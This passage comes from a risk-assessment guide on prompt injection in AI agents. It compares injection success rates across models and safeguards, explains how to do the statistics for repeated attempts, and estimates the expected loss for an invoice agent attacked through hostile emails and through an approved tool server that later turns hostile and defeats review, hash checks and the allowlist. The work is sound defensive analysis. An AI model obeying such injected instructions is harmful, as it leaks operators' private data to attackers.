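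| Setting | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, newer attacker | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Graphical interface | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
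| Browser | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Coding is by far the weakest setting here, although it looked like the safest in the February tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the newer attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, an advantage real attackers rarely have, and treats the result as a stress test. The result is still a reason not to rely on a low rate measured with last year's attacker.

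Cheaper models have also improved. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Operators should look up the exact version they use, because new versions replace old ones. Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection as a separate part of the successor's system card.

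### Why figures from different tests cannot be ranked

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition. In another Gray Swan test, the success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The first figure covers all participants' attempts, including clumsy ones, and counts an attack as successful only if it met the judges' criteria, which usually included concealment. The second comes from attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. If the two figures appeared under different model names, a reader would wrongly conclude that one model was nine times as safe as the other.

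OpenAI gives two figures for GPT-6 Astra, and neither can be converted into the other. The model's failure rate per query against OpenAI's own attacker is 0.21%, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts from Gray Swan's set is 8.5%.

The attacks also change. The rates for both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose between July and September, although the models were supposedly the same. Gray Swan had added newer attacks, and Anthropic had changed its procedure so that safety classifiers were active. Models that take part in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants tailor attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparisons.

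Some figures reflect a model other than the one they name. When a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity request, Fable 5.1's product passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer coding attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, since the requests it answered could have been the easier ones. But the operator of a coding agent would get the whole system, so the 56.87% figure is more relevant.

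The closest to a fair comparison is between Fable 5.1's 1.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%. The attack sets are nearly the same size, come from the same competitions and allow the same number of attempts. Anthropic tested without its injection probes, while OpenAI tested a version with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 probably resists these particular attacks better, which is a reason to try it first, but the finance team would still need to test it with the team's own tools.

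### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At OpenAI's rate of 0.21%, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%. Even a rate this low may therefore be inadequate for an agent that reads many hostile messages.

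Real attempts are not independent, however. The table compares Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 with what the formula predicts from the first row.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The July results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar gap. The formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, based on the 3.1% rate at one attempt, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

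The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 47% of the time against one deployment in ten and never against the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 4.7%. After ten attempts, the weak deployment has almost certainly failed and the others have not, so the overall rate is about 10%, well below the 38% from the formula. Further attempts hardly change it. An average rate gives little indication of which group a particular deployment belongs to, which is the main reason to test one's own.

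If attempts aren't independent only because some situations are easier to attack than others, the formula overstates the risk, and 88% is an upper limit. The risk can exceed the formula's estimate if an attacker learns from each failure, because the chance of success then rises with each attempt.

The third calculation concerns tests with no successes at all. In July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in any of 129 browser scenarios, which led to the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. To find the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of seeing no successes to 5%:

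(1 − *p*)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 2.3%

A system that failed in one scenario out of 44 would therefore have a 5% chance of passing this test. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, but attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so 129 is the safer number to use. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones tested. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so much of the protection came from auto mode. A company that builds its own agent on the same model should not assume it has that protection.

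The same formula shows that an operator needs 299 independent trials without a success to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to claim that it is below 0.1%. The trials have to vary in the ways that real attacks do, so rerunning one email 299 times would not count.

### The expected loss for the invoice agent

A rough estimate of the yearly loss multiplies four quantities:

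loss = exposure × obedience × open route × value lost

Exposure is the number of attacks that reach the agent in a year. Obedience is the chance that the agent follows an attack's instructions, and open route is the chance that the data then reaches the attacker. Value lost is the average cost of a theft. Each kind of attack needs its own estimate. The table covers hostile emails and an enrichment server that turns hostile after approval. All of its numbers are illustrative assumptions.

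| | Hostile emails | Hostile enrichment server |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure per year | 10 | 0.02 |
| Obedience | 1% | 40% |
| Open route | 2% | 100% |
| Value lost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $200 | $800 |

The email figures assume that the agent reads 20,000 messages a year and that one in 2,000 contains an injection aimed at stealing data. The obedience rate is about five times the rate in OpenAI's test, to allow for a weaker model or a better attacker. The allowlist blocks nearly every route, and the 2% figure allows for a route that nobody found.

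The server figures are based on an assumed one in 50 chance each year that the publisher, or someone who has broken into its systems, decides to steal data. The tool's description stays the same, so the hash check raises no alarm, but the server answers bank checks with an error message that asks for the customer's unpaid invoices. If the agent makes 250 checks in the week before anyone notices, a 0.21% success rate gives a 41% chance of at least one success, which the table rounds to 40%. That could be too high, because an agent that resists a message once will probably resist it again, or too low, because the server receives every call and its operator can keep rewriting the message until the agent sends the invoices.

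On these assumptions, the expected loss is $1,000 a year because the company has about a 1% chance each year of losing $100,000. The company should consider whether it could absorb a $100,000 loss, since any actual loss would be that large rather than the $1,000 average.

The exposure figure for the enrichment server is the least certain, because postmark-mcp is one of very few confirmed cases. If one server in five became malicious each year, the expected loss from this attack would be $8,000. The estimate is more useful for comparing controls than for predicting losses. If the team adopts the single-supplier lookup and a gateway that permits only the three approved fields, the server can receive little more than supplier records. If those records are worth $5,000, the expected loss from the server falls from $800 to $40. Switching to a model that follows injected instructions half as often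 would save only $400, and the server could still take all the data.

### One hostile server and several failed layers

Multiplying the failure rates of separate controls gives a sound estimate of the remaining risk only if the controls fail independently. For example, if tool review misses 10% of hostile tools, the model follows 1% of injections, and the allowlist has a usable gap 2% of the time, the product is 0.002%, or one theft in 50,000 attacks.

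Multiplying in this way is correct only if the controls fail independently. The general rule for three controls *A*, *B* and *C* is

P(all fail) = P(*A* fails) × P(*B* fails, given that *A* failed) × P(*C* fails, given that both failed)

For the hostile enrichment server, the later probabilities are much higher than the averages. The server has already passed review, so that control has certainly failed. It is also on the allowlist, so egress control is certain to fail too. The agent contacts the server hundreds of times, which raises the chance of obedience from 1% to 40%. The chance of theft is therefore 100% × 40% × 100%, or 40%, which is 20,000 times the first estimate. Approval caused most of the difference because it also put the server on the allowlist and gave it repeated access to the model.

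Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat auto mode's two layers independently, because one inspects incoming data and the other outgoing actions. Acting at different points helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the layers fail independently. With the newer coding attacker, the probes reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, a cut of 80%. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, they reduced it only from 19.47% to 15.76%, a cut of 19%. If the probes failed independently of the model, the two cuts should have been similar. Attacks subtle enough to deceive Sonnet 5 may also tend to get past the probes. Whatever the cause, the probes have no single failure rate that an operator could multiply by the model's.

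The team can look for shared failures by listing, for each outside party, every control that party could defeat alone. For the enrichment server's publisher, the list includes the tool review, the hash check on an unchanged description, and the allowlist. The gateway is not on the list because the company runs it and the publisher can't change which fields it permits.

### Accepting, restricting or refusing

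The operator should set the limits before testing, because it is easy to find a reason to accept a result once a project depends on it. A deployment is acceptable if it meets all of these conditions:

- No marked data reached anyone who was not entitled to it, in enough varied trials to support the limit on the attack success rate.
- For every destination, the operator knows who can read the data and is willing to let them have it.
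- If any one approved party turned hostile, the loss would stay below a fixed amount.
- The expected loss from all other attacks is small compared with the value of the work.
- A named person will repeat the tests after changes and can shut the agent down.

The operator should restrict the deployment if data leaked through a route that can be narrowed, or if the agent often obeyed injected instructions but no data leaked. In the second case, one later mistake in the allowlist could let the same attacks steal data. The operator can remove data or tools, require approval for unusual transfers, or limit the agent to a few fixed tasks. The tests then have to start again because the restrictions have changed the system.

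An operator should refuse to deploy an agent if they cannot close a route through which losses would exceed the limit, or if they cannot observe what data leaves, as with some tools that run on a provider's servers. They should also refuse if the agent has to combine private data, strangers' text and open internet access with nobody available to approve what it sends.

Suppose the finance team sets a limit of $10,000 for any one approved party. The agent in Microsoft's story exceeds that limit because the enrichment server alone could take invoices worth $100,000, and a more resistant model would not change that. The supplier lookup and the gateway reduce the most the server could take to about $5,000. If 299 varied trials then produce no leak, the team can accept the agent with an expected loss of about $240 a year, most of it from hostile emails.
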